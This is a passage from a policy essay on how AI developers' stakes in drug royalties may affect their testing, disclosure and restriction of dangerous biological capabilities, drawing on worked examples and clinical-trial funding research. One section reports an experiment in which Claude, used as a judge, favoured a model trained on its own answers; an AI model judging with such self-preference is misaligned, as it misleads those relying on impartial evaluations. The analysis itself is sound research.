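Economists disagree about whether less testing is a bad thing. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concludes that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to gather information, and that requiring sellers to disclose is socially desirable. Some information is "mere foreknowledge", which helps one side get a better price without making anything more valuable. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that voluntary disclosure can sometimes be better than mandatory disclosure when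 sellers know more than buyers even before they investigate. AI developers are in that position, since they know what they trained a model on and have usually seen its scores on cheap tests before they consider an expensive one. A dangerous-capability finding is also more than mere foreknowledge, because acting on it could prevent an attack. There is therefore more reason to worry about too little testing for AI models than for the sales that Shavell analysed.

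### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how a discovery stake might change a developer's decision. Suppose a developer must disclose any dangerous finding, and disclosure would force it to restrict its model. A proposed laboratory trial costs $2 million and has a 30% chance of producing such a finding. The restrictions would cut the developer's biology income by 20%, but they would also reduce its expected liability by $60 million. Expected liability here means the damages the developer might have to pay if someone misused the model, weighted by how likely that is.

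The developer earns $200 million from selling access to biologists. A 20% cut would cost it $40 million, and a 30% chance of that is an expected loss of $12 million. Adding the $2 million fee brings the trial's expected cost to $14 million. The expected benefit is 30% of $60 million, or $18 million, so the developer runs the trial.

Now give the same developer a discovery stake worth another $200 million. The restrictions would cut this income by 20% as well.

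| | Usage revenue only | Usage revenue and stake |
|---|---|---|
| Biology income | $200m | $400m |
| Cost of running the trial | $2m | $2m |
| Expected loss of income | $12m | $24m |
| Total expected cost | $14m | $26m |
| Expected liability avoided | $18m | $18m |
| Net result of testing | gain of $4m | loss of $8m |

The developer now skips the trial. The general rule is that it tests only if

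*pL* > *c* + *pr*(*U* + *S*),

where *p* is the chance of a dangerous finding, *L* the liability that restrictions would avoid, *c* the cost of the trial, *r* the share of income lost to restrictions, *U* the usage revenue and *S* the value of the stake. With these numbers, any stake above about $67 million is enough to stop the trial.

The stake also makes the developer less willing to investigate as its suspicion grows. If a cheap written test raises the chance of a dangerous finding from 30% to 90%, a developer without the stake has more reason to run the trial, because its expected gain rises from $4 million to $16 million. With the stake, the trial's expected loss rises from $8 million to $20 million.

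The same figures apply to the decision to restrict a model. Suppose the developer learns of the danger by accident and has no duty to tell anyone. Without the stake, restricting the model costs $40 million and avoids $60 million in liability, so the developer restricts it. With the stake, restricting costs $80 million, which is more than the liability, so it would be cheaper to leave the model open and say nothing.

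The duty to disclose can itself deter testing and fixes here. Suppose the developer could keep a dangerous finding private and quietly add a filter that costs only 5% of its biology income and avoids $40 million in liability. The filter would cost the developer with the stake $20 million, so a dangerous finding would be worth $20 million to it. A 30% chance of that is worth $6 million, more than the $2 million the trial costs, so the developer would test in secret and fix part of the problem. Under a duty to disclose that forces the full restrictions, it would neither test nor fix anything.

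This result does not depend on the money coming from drugs. A developer with $300 million in usage revenue and no stake would also skip the trial, because the expected cost of $20 million would exceed the benefit of $18 million. A stake adds income that depends on biology, so the developer has more to lose from a biological finding. But the developer with the stake would run the trial if the avoided liability were above roughly $87 million. It would also do so if a clean result were worth more than about $11 million to it in reassured customers, a benefit that the example leaves out.

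### How well the premises hold

Safety frameworks such as OpenAI's tie safeguards to capabilities, so on paper a dangerous finding leads fairly reliably to restrictions. But a developer can also restrict a model without such a finding, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. If a rule requires restrictions until the developer can rule out the danger, the developer can't avoid them by not testing. An untested model is treated as dangerous, much as Grossman's sceptical buyer assumes the worst of an unlabelled box, and the developer has a reason to test in the hope of lifting the restrictions. However, the tests may not be good enough to lift them. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current tests generally could not rule out a given harmful capability. If no result can clear the model, a developer with a stake may prefer to argue that the rule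 should not apply.

Whether restrictions would cut discovery income depends on the drugs. Blocking detailed questions about viruses could reduce the income of a developer that shares in a partner's antivirals. It would probably have little effect on Anthropic's two muscle-disease programmes or Isomorphic's drug design. The 20% loss in the example may be too low for antivirals and much too high for the other work. A developer could also exempt its partners from the restrictions and lose almost nothing, a point central to the argument that a stake makes developers more careful.

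Developers largely control their own tests, and they can limit what a test finds by keeping it short. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* treats a test as an estimate of the lower bound of a model's dangerous abilities, meaning that the model can do at least as much as the test found. An evaluator who spends two days coaxing answers out of a model will usually find no more than an evaluator who spends two months, but both can truthfully report that they tested it. A developer with a stake could save money and avoid bad news by testing briefly, and the resulting system card would look more reassuring than one that reported no test.

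The choice of test also affects how much outsiders learn. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) models a seller that does not know the quality of its product and chooses both how to test it and what to reveal, and concludes that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate. By analogy, AI developers who choose their own tests might prefer to announce that a model stayed below a threshold, without showing how close it came. Requiring a test does not fully solve this, because the requirement may cover only some cases. Polinsky and Shavell point out that American rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for anyone heavier.

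Once a developer releases a model, other people can test it. If a university publishes the finding that the developer avoided, the developer faces the restrictions anyway, along with questions about why it didn't look. This possibility gives developers more reason to test, which weakens the argument that a stake makes them test less, particularly for cheap tests that a small team can run. It matters less for long laboratory trials, or for models that a developer uses only in its own drug research.

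A developer might skip a test on a lawyer's advice, for reasons unrelated to royalties. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) notes that verifying a capability could be a crime, for instance if the only way to confirm that a model had designed a working controlled substance was to make it.

Outsiders have trouble telling what a developer did not test. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish the results of risk evaluations but often say little about their methods, and rarely give enough detail for anyone to repeat the work. Only some let outside evaluators test a model before release. Of the four premises, the difficulty outsiders face has the best direct support, while the claim that restrictions would noticeably reduce discovery income has the least.

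### Conscience and motivated reasoning

The worked example treats the developer as one person maximizing profit. Real developers employ scientists who would be horrified to help cause an epidemic, and many of those who run safety tests chose the work because they worry about such disasters. Professional norms also discourage scientists from withholding results. Such employees may run the trial despite the calculated loss of $8 million, because the calculation leaves out most of what they care about.

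This reply is persuasive against the idea that developers cynically suppress what they know, but weaker against the idea that they deliberately avoid finding out. A scientist who would resign rather than hide a result may lack the budget to commission a trial, and may never hear that a colleague proposed one. Staff who did object had few protected options in 2024, when *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* reported that AI company employees had no whistleblower protections and that many had signed non-disclosure agreements.

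Developers can be biased without acting in bad faith. People tend to judge evidence more leniently when it supports a conclusion they want to reach, usually without noticing, which is known as motivated reasoning. A manager who expects a drug deal might sincerely decide that a worrying score came from a flawed test, or that a trial could wait until the next model. Each decision would be defensible on its own, but several years of such decisions could leave the developer knowing much less than it would have without the deal.

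Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, offer some evidence that good faith is not enough to keep an evaluator impartial. They worry about companies that sell training data to AI developers and also rank those developers' models. To simulate two such companies, they used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of the companies' experts. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a smaller model on each set. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two copies on 805 queries. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers about 51% of the time, while Claude preferred it only 39% of the time and favoured the copy trained on its own answers. The researchers had not told either judge to be partial.

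The judges in this experiment were AI models with no income to protect, and their bias came from a preference for familiar answers. The result supports the claim that an honest evaluator can be biased, but it cannot show that money causes bias. The closest evidence on that question comes from clinical trials, where researchers with and without industry funding have studied the same kinds of drugs.

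## The view that a stake makes developers more careful

A developer can also lose a discovery stake through carelessness. If someone used its model to make a weapon, governments might ban the model, drug companies might end their partnerships, and research that was years from earning a royalty might stop. On the optimistic view, a developer with a stake therefore tests its model more thoroughly and restricts it more readily than one that only sells access. This view rests on four predictions about what would be profitable, and the evidence for them is mostly by analogy.

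### Income that arrives late

OpenAI estimates that a new medicine takes roughly 10 to 15 years to get from the discovery of a target to approval in the United States. Royalties start only after approval. The hypothetical biotech firm discussed earlier could pay a developer either $1 million a year for access or a 2% royalty. If a scandal closed the developer's biology business after eight years, a developer that sold access would already have collected $8 million. A developer that chose the royalty would have more reason to prevent the scandal, because it would have collected nothing by then and the drug that could have paid it $20 million a year might never be finished.

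The argument is weaker if the scandal comes after a drug is on the market, because patients can keep taking the drug even if a government bans the model that helped design it. The developer would then keep its royalty but lose sales of access to the model. The argument works best for unfinished drugs, such as those in Isomorphic's and Anthropic's programmes today.

Companies also give less weight to money they will gain or lose far in the future. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) shows this with the American chemical company DuPont, which for six decades released PFOA, a toxic chemical used to make Teflon. In 1984 its executives learned that PFOA had entered the water supplies of nearby communities. They could have stopped using it or paid for fairly cheap measures to contain it, but they did neither and doubled production. Company insiders called PFOA their "number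 one legal issue", so they knew they might be punished. But DuPont only started paying significant penalties 33 years later, and Shapira and Zingales calculate that a $1 billion penalty in 2017 was equivalent to $100 million in 1984. Polluting was more profitable as long as the executives put the odds of being caught and punished below 19%.

That calculation implies a discount rate of about 7% a year. At the same rate, a $100 million royalty payment due in 15 years is worth about $35 million today. The delay that is supposed to make developers careful therefore also reduces the present value of their stake.

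DuPont is a single case, and PFOA harmed people slowly, whereas a biological attack would make headlines at once. Shapira and Zingales conclude that fear for a company's reputation works when harm is immediate, concentrated and certain, and fails when it is delayed, dispersed and probabilistic. The harm from an attack would be immediate, but it is only a possibility when a developer decides whether to pay for a trial.

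A developer can also lose its stake through a rival's mistake. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that a serious incident involving any company's advanced AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. If five developers each posed the same small risk, a developer that eliminated its own risk would reduce the danger to its drug income by only about a fifth, but would bear the full burden of its caution.

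### What drug companies ask of a partner

Drug companies work under regulators who can inspect their records and refuse their products, so they employ people used to documenting risks. Before committing a drug programme to an AI developer for ten years, a drug company would normally check the developer's finances, conduct and legal exposure. It could also ask to see the developer's safety tests, require notice of any serious misuse, and reserve the right to end the deal if the developer broke its own safety framework. A developer that wanted the deal might then run a safety test it would otherwise have skipped. It is hard to know whether existing contracts contain such terms, because companies usually publish the payments and keep much of the rest private.

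Wan and colleagues found that the four companies in their index that focus on business customers were considerably more transparent than those that sell to consumers or to both. Three of them took the top three places, and IBM scored 95 out of 100. But the index covers many subjects besides dangerous capabilities, including training data and computing power, and selling to businesses usually means selling access. The result suggests that business customers may make a developer more open, but it doesn't show that a share in those customers' discoveries has any further effect.

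A drug company also asks mainly about dangers to itself. If it uses a model to design antibodies, it needs to know whether the model might leak its data or invent results. It has less reason to ask whether a stranger could use the model to make a toxin, unless it expects the scandal to damage its own reputation. It may even press for looser filters, since every wrongly refused question delays its chemists. An established company's habits of compliance don't guarantee that it will act responsibly. Shapira and Zingales chose to study DuPont partly because its size and its reputation for long-term thinking made it an unlikely offender.

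### Restricting everyone except the partners

In the worked example, a $200 million stake led the developer to skip a $2 million trial, because restrictions would have cut its income from the stake by 20%. But that income comes from a few partners, whom the developer could vet and exempt. Suppose that restrictions then cut it by only 2%, or $4 million, while still costing $40 million in lost access sales. A 30% chance of losing this $44 million is an expected loss of $13.2 million, and the trial's fee brings the total to $15.2 million. This is less than the $18 million of expected liability that testing avoids, so the trial is again worthwhile for the developer.

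If *s* is the share of the stake's income lost to restrictions and the other letters keep their meanings, the developer tests when

*pL* > *c* + *p*(*rU* + *sS*).

With *s* at 2%, only a stake above about $667 million would stop the trial, compared with $67 million before.

This makes the stake nearly harmless, but it doesn't make the developer more careful than one with no stake, which gained $4 million from testing. This one gains $2.8 million. The stake helps if it replaces usage revenue. A developer that earns all its $400 million from access would lose $8 million by running the trial. If it earned $50 million from access and $350 million from exempted partners, it would gain $10.9 million.

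A stake could also make developers more careful if restrictions protect it from a scandal, as in the argument about late income. If restrictions reduce the chance of losing the whole stake by *d*, they save *dS* and cost *sS*, so a larger stake favours caution whenever *d* is greater than *s*. With partners exempted, restrictions would need to cut that chance by more than 2 percentage points, which is plausible if a ban is a real possibility. Without exemptions, the cut would need to exceed 20 points, which is much less plausible.

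All this assumes that the group of exempted users stays small, but it may grow, as the group eligible for OpenAI's biology model, GPT-Rosalind, did in 2026. In May, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* described trusted access for vetted developers and US government partners. In September, OpenAI opened applications to eligible organizations worldwide, according to BioTender's Chinese article *OpenAI全新生命科学模型曝光，或瞄准AI制药* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* added sponsored access for eligible university laboratories. OpenAI had no known discovery stakes, so the expansion can't be blamed on one. It may also have vetted every new user well, but each addition still gives more people access to the model.

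A discovery stake would give a developer that depends on royalties good reason to want many partners. At the 8% success rate that Novartis's chief executive cited, the developer would need stakes in nine independent drug programmes to have a better than even chance of at least one success, and in 28 to have a 90% chance.

### Danger as an advertisement

A high virology score can attract drug companies, so a developer looking for partners might gain by publishing it. It might gain more if it is offering a share in discoveries rather than a subscription, because the partner is risking years of work on the model's skill. Ortutay describes AI's enormous risk and enormous potential together as in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, and notes that the company courts business customers by stressing its attention to safety.

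But developers can advertise in a less alarming way. BioTender reports that OpenAI's June version of GPT-Rosalind scored 27.5% on MedChemBench, a test of medicinal chemistry, compared with 25.1% for the company's general-purpose GPT-5.5. A drug company can use such a score to judge how well the model does the kind of work it needs, without any mention of weapons. Developers also choose their tone to suit the audience. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as an attempt to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

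A developer that publishes dangerous-capability results to attract customers also has reason to leave out the poor ones and to describe a borderline result as a breakthrough. Outsiders would get more information, but they could not assume it was accurate.

### The company that published its own warning

In March 2022 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina firm that uses AI to look for treatments for rare and infectious diseases, published a dangerous finding about its own drug-design software. The organizers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats had invited the company to speak about how people could misuse such technology. While preparing the talk, its chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a colleague, Fabio Urbina, found that the software could propose thousands of toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons. They presented the result in 2021, then published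 it in a scientific journal with two arms control specialists, Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi.

The four wanted to give others in AI drug discovery a "wake-up call", according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review, notes that they withheld operational detail and that nobody made or tested the molecules. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that Ekins and Urbina had been uneasy about running the program at all and decided not to narrow down its results. They and their co-authors suggested waiting lists and other limits on who could use such software. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher, replied that what seems possible in theory often fails in real weapons programmes, and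 that regulation could be premature.

Publishing brought the company a lot of attention. Ekins met White House science officials, the CIA, and the Defense and State departments, according to NCBiotech's *Collaborations Pharmaceuticals Featured in New Netflix Documentary, Highlights Risks of AI*. In a talk, *The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Chemical Security* (Ekins, 2024), he listed an invitation from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty banning chemical weapons. He also reported that multiple companies, institutes and government organizations had approached the firm about "collaborations, business ideas." This fits the advertising argument, although Ekins did not say whether any of the approaches earned the firm money.

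Collaborations had a discovery stake because it was developing its own drugs, including a treatment for Batten disease, a fatal inherited disorder. The case therefore disproves any claim that a stake always keeps a company quiet, but it is much weaker evidence that stakes encourage openness. Most of the firm's operating capital came from grants, more than 20 of them by July 2024, worth about $21.2 million. A US defence agency was already funding its work on nerve agents and was unlikely to withdraw because of a warning about chemical weapons. The firm probably risked less income by publishing than a large developer with a valuable royalty would. Other companies may also have made similar discoveries and told nobody.

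The company also had not looked for the danger. Ekins told NCBiotech that misuse was "the last thing on my mind" when running a small drug company. Issues in Science and Technology's *When All Research Is Dual Use* points out that the warning came after the software existed, and only because its makers happened to be invited to a security conference. It adds that scientists are neither trained nor rewarded to consider the social consequences of their work. The case suggests that a company can benefit from publishing a dangerous finding, but this firm's share in its own drugs had not prompted it to run the test.

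### Careful in private

Only one of the four arguments, the one about advertising, gives a developer a reason to tell the public about dangerous capabilities. A developer that fears a scandal could test and restrict more but publish less, like the hypothetical developer with a royalty on antivirals.

A larger stake could even strengthen the motive for secrecy. Shapira and Zingales warn that heavier penalties do not reduce a company's incentive to suppress information and may increase it, because the company has more to lose if the information comes out. A royalty that a scandal would destroy works like an extra penalty. It gives the developer more reason to prevent an attack, but also more reason to hide an alarming test result if it thinks publishing it would cause a scandal. DuPont's regulators relied largely on chemical companies to report damning findings about their own products. According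 to Shapira and Zingales, this encouraged makers of very profitable chemicals to suppress what they knew and avoid paying for further tests.

Even a developer that protects its stake perfectly is protecting only its own money. If an epidemic does $10 trillion of damage and the developer responsible is worth $900 billion, its shareholders can lose their whole investment and still bear only 9% of the harm. Adding a drug royalty worth $10 billion to the company's value raises this share to 9.1%. The royalty barely narrows the gap between the developer's losses and everyone else's, though it might influence a decision about a $2 million trial.

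Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, criticizes the company's prospectus for containing little about the risks to the rest of society. The omission is unsurprising, because a prospectus exists to warn investors. Chakravorti proposes a second document about public risks. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation partly answers the criticism, but its directors would have the same duties to the public if it sold both of its muscle-disease programmes.

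## The view that a stake changes little

The pessimistic and optimistic views both assume that a discovery stake is large enough to influence a developer. Sceptics think drug income is too small, late and uncertain to matter beside the money a developer earns from selling access and its wish to release models before its rivals do. If they are right, the developer would test for, report and restrict dangerous capabilities in the same way without the stake. There are good figures for the sums involved, but the claim that small sums have little influence is only a prediction.

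### What one royalty is worth today

If a developer takes a 3% royalty on a new drug programme and the drug sells $1 billion a year for ten years, the developer collects $30 million a year, or $300 million in total.

At the 8% success rate used earlier, the expected income is $24 million. If approval takes 12 years, sales run from year 12 to year 22 and the average payment comes 17 years from now. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a dollar due then is worth about 20 cents today. The royalty's present value is therefore

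$300 million × 0.08 ÷ 1.10¹⁷ ≈ $4.75 million.

The developer in the worked example had an invented stake of $200 million. It would need about 42 such programmes to match that.

Published figures can replace two of these assumptions, the chance of approval and the royalty rate. CPHI Online's *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011-2020* gives a 5.7% chance of approval for conventional small molecules that enter human trials, and 9.1% for biologics such as antibodies. For AI-designed drugs, Santoro (2026) cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate of 9–18%. The chance is lower for a programme that has not yet reached human trials. Isomorphic's royalty rate in its Novartis contract starts in the middle single digits and rises with sales. Under the hypothetical bands used earlier, the royalty on a drug with sales of $1 billion would average 6.5%.

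| Royalty | Chance of approval | Value today | Programmes needed to reach $200m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | $4.75m | 42 |
| 3% | 5.7% | $3.4m | 59 |
| 3% | 9.1% | $5.4m | 37 |
| 3% | 18% | $10.7m | 19 |
| 6.5% | 5.7% | $7.3m | 27 |
| 6.5% | 18% | $23.1m | 9 |

Lowering the discount rate to 7%, or making every payment five years earlier, would raise the original $4.75 million to about $7.6 million. Sales matter most, because a drug that sold $200 million a year would be worth only a fifth as much to the developer.

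The calculation leaves out milestone payments, which come sooner than royalties and are more likely to be paid. A $10 million payment with a 50% chance of coming due in three years is worth about $3.8 million today, nearly as much as the 3% royalty. A contract like Isomorphic's is therefore worth considerably more than its royalty alone.

### Comparison with the rest of the business

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. At that rate, the company takes in $4.75 million every 37 minutes and $200 million every 26 hours. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports OpenAI's revenue for the same period. By the end of November, OpenAI was taking in roughly $50 billion a year, or $4.75 million about every 50 minutes, according to Forlini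 (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

The royalty is also small compared with Anthropic's adjusted profit. The company made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, but excluding stock-based pay and some charitable charges, it made an operating profit of roughly $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue. The royalty is about 0.2% of that profit.

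Comparing the royalty with total revenue favours the sceptics, because a dangerous biological finding mainly threatens sales to biologists. But those sales may be large. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic sets out its biopharma ambitions in IPO doc* (2026) reports that nine of the ten biggest drug companies have signed up to use Claude. If biology made up 1% of Anthropic's revenue, it would bring in about $680 million a year, more than 140 times the value of the royalty.

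The worked example shows why a small stake would rarely change a decision. In it, a developer runs the $2 million trial if its total biology income is below about $267 million. A $4.75 million royalty therefore changes the decision only if usage revenue is between about $262 million and $267 million. Outside that range, the developer makes the same choice with or without the royalty. A $200 million stake would change the decision over a much wider range of usage revenue, from about $67 million to $267 million.

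Competition involves much larger sums than these royalties. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, 126 times the value of one such royalty. Forlini writes that OpenAI's revenue was about 20% below its internal expectations, partly because its latest model disappointed users. That implies a shortfall of about $12.5 billion a year. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic claims in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it develops AI that can improve itself.

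A developer under this pressure has reason to avoid slow tests. If an eight-week laboratory trial delayed a release and cost Anthropic 1% of its revenue over those weeks, the loss would be about $100 million, or more than 20 royalties. If the sceptics are right, developers may still test and publish too little, but because of usage revenue and competition rather than a stake in discoveries.

### Why royalty deals may not spread

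Albergotti doubts that drug companies will accept royalties in return for free software. He compares the idea to giving Stephen King a free copy of Microsoft Word for a share of his next book. He thinks AI can suggest plenty of candidate drugs, but clinical trials are what hold medicine back, so the software contributes too little to justify a share of sales.

Santoro gives figures that support this. Insilico Medicine, an AI drug company, reported going from choosing a target to a finished drug candidate in about 18 months for roughly $2.6 million. Bringing a drug to market costs about $2.6 billion, mostly for trials and failures. By 2022 some 150 firms were using AI to design small molecules, and Santoro argues that this competition drives down what any of them can charge. A 3% royalty with an expected cost of $4.75 million would be a poor bargain for a drug company that could do all the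 early work for $2.6 million or pay a rival developer an ordinary access fee.

The two sides would also have to agree on which drugs the model had helped to discover. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) notes that AI can contribute at several steps and that there is no agreed standard for calling a drug AI-discovered. Isomorphic's contracts avoid much of this problem because the company works on particular targets for each partner. The problem is harder for a general-purpose model that one chemist uses to summarize papers and another to plan experiments.

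Still, drug companies do agree to pay for success when an AI firm delivers drug candidates rather than software. Eli Lilly agreed in March 2026 to pay Insilico up to $2.75 billion, with $115 million upfront, according to IntuitionLabs. Altman's answer to Albergotti is that scientific discovery with AI will need so much capital that OpenAI might sometimes act as an investor. The drug company would then give up a share of its sales for money as well as software, which is a much more common arrangement.

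Outsiders might not know whether such deals had begun. The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Teams with Novo Nordisk to Speed Prescription Drug Development* mentions Friar's suggestion that OpenAI could take a share of drug sales, and reports that neither company answered a request for comment.

### How AI-designed drugs have fared in trials

Royalties would be worth more if AI-designed drugs succeeded more often. So far, these drugs' advantage appears mainly in Phase 1, the first trials in people, which check safety. The Boston Consulting Group analysed about two dozen AI-discovered molecules and found that 80–90% succeeded in Phase 1, compared with about half of drugs historically. In Phase 2, which first tests whether a drug seems to work, about 40% succeeded.

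Santoro calls 40% ordinary. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* gives an industry average of 29%, which would make 40% an improvement. But the data firm PitchBook, BioSpace's source, counted only 10 completed trials by AI-focused biotech firms, so a single result could change the rate by ten percentage points or more. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compared AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies with similar programmes that did not use AI. The AI-enabled group had a 75% success rate in Phase 1, well above the other group, but the two had about the same rate in Phase 2. Too few programmes had finished Phase 3, the large confirmatory trials, to compare.

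Individual drugs have had mixed results. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that Verge Genomics' drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, did not get past an early trial. Recursion dropped its lead AI-discovered programme in 2025. Insilico's drug for lung scarring did better. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 mL on the top dose and fell by 20.3 mL on a placebo. Insilico began Phase 3 in September 2026.

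As of late 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved any AI-discovered drug. The closest to approval was zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, and the FDA expected to decide on it in early 2027. In its two main Phase 3 trials, 69–71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% on a placebo. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered the pill using physics simulations and machine learning, but does not want it called the first AI drug.

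Albergotti writes that AI-created drugs are no more likely than others to win approval. The Boston Consulting Group's estimate roughly doubles the odds, but it assumes that AI-designed drugs will do as well as others in Phase 3. Both positions rely on drugs that companies designed years ago. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, so the drug's results are weak evidence of what a 2026 model can design. But even an 18% success rate would raise the value of a 3% royalty to only $10.7 million.

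### Stakes that pay before a drug is sold

The sceptics' calculation omits the rise in share price that a promising drug could bring a developer. *Valuing Pharmaceutical Drug Innovations* (Aryal, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2022) estimated the value of drugs from how share prices responded to announcements about their development. If a developer worth $1 trillion rose by 0.1% on news of a promising drug, its shareholders would gain $1 billion, about 210 times the value of the royalty above. Such news could also benefit OpenAI, which is still private and, according to Forlini, struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round.

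For this to affect safety decisions, investors would have to react to drug news about a company that earns nearly all its money elsewhere. The estimates by Aryal and colleagues are for smaller firms, where one drug can make up much of the company's value. The developer would also have to expect a dangerous finding to undo the gain, and the gain would have to come from its own stake in a drug. Anthropic's prospectus describes drug discovery by its customers, its partners and its own researchers together, so investors might buy its shares because they expect the company to sell more access to its models.

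Equity and full ownership can also be worth much more than a 3% royalty. Aryal and colleagues estimate that an average drug not yet tested in people is worth $50 million after allowing for risk, delay and future costs. That is more than ten times the value of the royalty. Two average programmes would be worth $100 million, enough to stop the trial in the worked example. Investors valued Chai Discovery, a two-year-old AI drug startup, at $3.8 billion in July 2026, so a tenth of its equity would have been worth $380 million.

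Anthropic owns two programmes at this stage, but they are probably worth less than average if drug companies are right that such diseases are unprofitable to treat. For the stake to matter, restrictions on Claude would also have to reduce the programmes' value, which is doubtful because Anthropic could exempt its own researchers. Owning a drug therefore makes the stake larger but may make it less relevant to decisions about public access.

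### Small sums and the people who receive them

A sum that is trivial to a company can matter a great deal to some of its staff. Suppose a developer promises a ten-person drug team 5% of the value of a $50 million programme. Each member could expect $250,000, and the team's budget and reputation might also depend on the programme. The team would have a strong reason to oppose a restriction that slowed its work, even if the chief executive took no interest in the programme.

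A drug team's bonus can affect safety decisions only if the team has a say in them. It may have one, because a developer may employ few biologists and ask the same people to design drugs and judge evaluations. If a separate group with its own budget makes those decisions, the bonus matters much less. How developers pay their drug teams and whom they consult about biological safeguards would be better evidence of a stake's influence than the size of any royalty.

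Psychologists and economists have also found that the size of a benefit is a poor guide to its influence. In experiments reported in *You Owe Me* (2017), Malmendier and Schmidt had participants choose between two products on behalf of someone else. A small gift from one producer made participants much more likely to choose its product, even though they understood why they had received the gift. *Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries* (DeJong et al., 2016) found that American doctors who had accepted even one meal promoting a drug, typically worth less than $20, prescribed that drug more often than doctors who had accepted none. The meals may not have caused all of this difference, since doctors who already liked a drug may have been more willing to accept one.

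These findings suggest by analogy that even a $4.75 million royalty could matter. The analogy holds only if a developer's staff would feel some obligation to a drug partner and favour it at the public's expense, as the participants favoured the producer. A royalty may not create that obligation, because people feel obliged to someone who does them a favour, and a royalty is a contract between companies. Ordinary customers can also do the staff small favours, such as buying them lunch. If such favours are enough to sway staff, the billions that developers earn from access may already have done so, and a discovery stake might add little.

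## Do financial stakes change what researchers find and publish?

Medicine has decades of experience with people testing products they profit from. Drug companies fund an estimated 70% of clinical trials (Oostrom 2024, *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*). Most large reviews find that company-funded trials favour the company's drug more often than other trials do. In the study with the best comparison, most of the difference seems to come from trials with disappointing results not being published in journals.

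All of this evidence applies to AI developers only by analogy. The analogy's main weakness is that a drug company usually hopes its trial will find an effect, while a developer may hope a dangerous-capability evaluation finds nothing.

### Company funding and favourable results

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, is a review for Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence. It combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 other studies found a product worked, about 64 of every 100 company-funded ones would.

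The company-funded studies did as well as the others on most standard checks of study quality, such as how they assigned patients to treatments. They did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and staff from knowing who receives which treatment. A reader who checked only these features would have had no reason to suspect bias.

These ratios do not prove that the money caused the difference, because a company may pay mainly for trials of drugs it already has good reason to think will work. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing trials of the same treatment. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) pooled eight studies that made such comparisons, covering 2,725 trials. It used a ratio that equals 1 if commercially funded trials and other trials find the same benefit, and falls below 1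 if the commercial trials exaggerate it. The overall ratio was 0.95, with a confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.06, which does not rule out that funding made no difference.

Nejstgaard and colleagues got a different result when they separated the studies by what each had measured. Studies that looked only at who paid gave a ratio of 1.06. Studies that looked at whether the funder could influence the trial gave 0.88, which means trials at high risk of such influence exaggerated benefits by 12% on average. This suggests funding affects results most when the funder also controls the research, as a developer does when it tests its own model. Nejstgaard and colleagues say the finding needs confirmation.

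Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues may provide it in *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, a larger project that assembled data on 4,936 trials. Their preliminary ratio, from about a fifth of the data, was 0.90, with an interval of 0.84 to 0.96.

### The same drugs with and without their maker

The drug company Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993, and over the next decade and a half it paid for 14 trials comparing Effexor with Prozac, a rival made by Eli Lilly. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three with other funding. All of the trials were randomized and double-blind.

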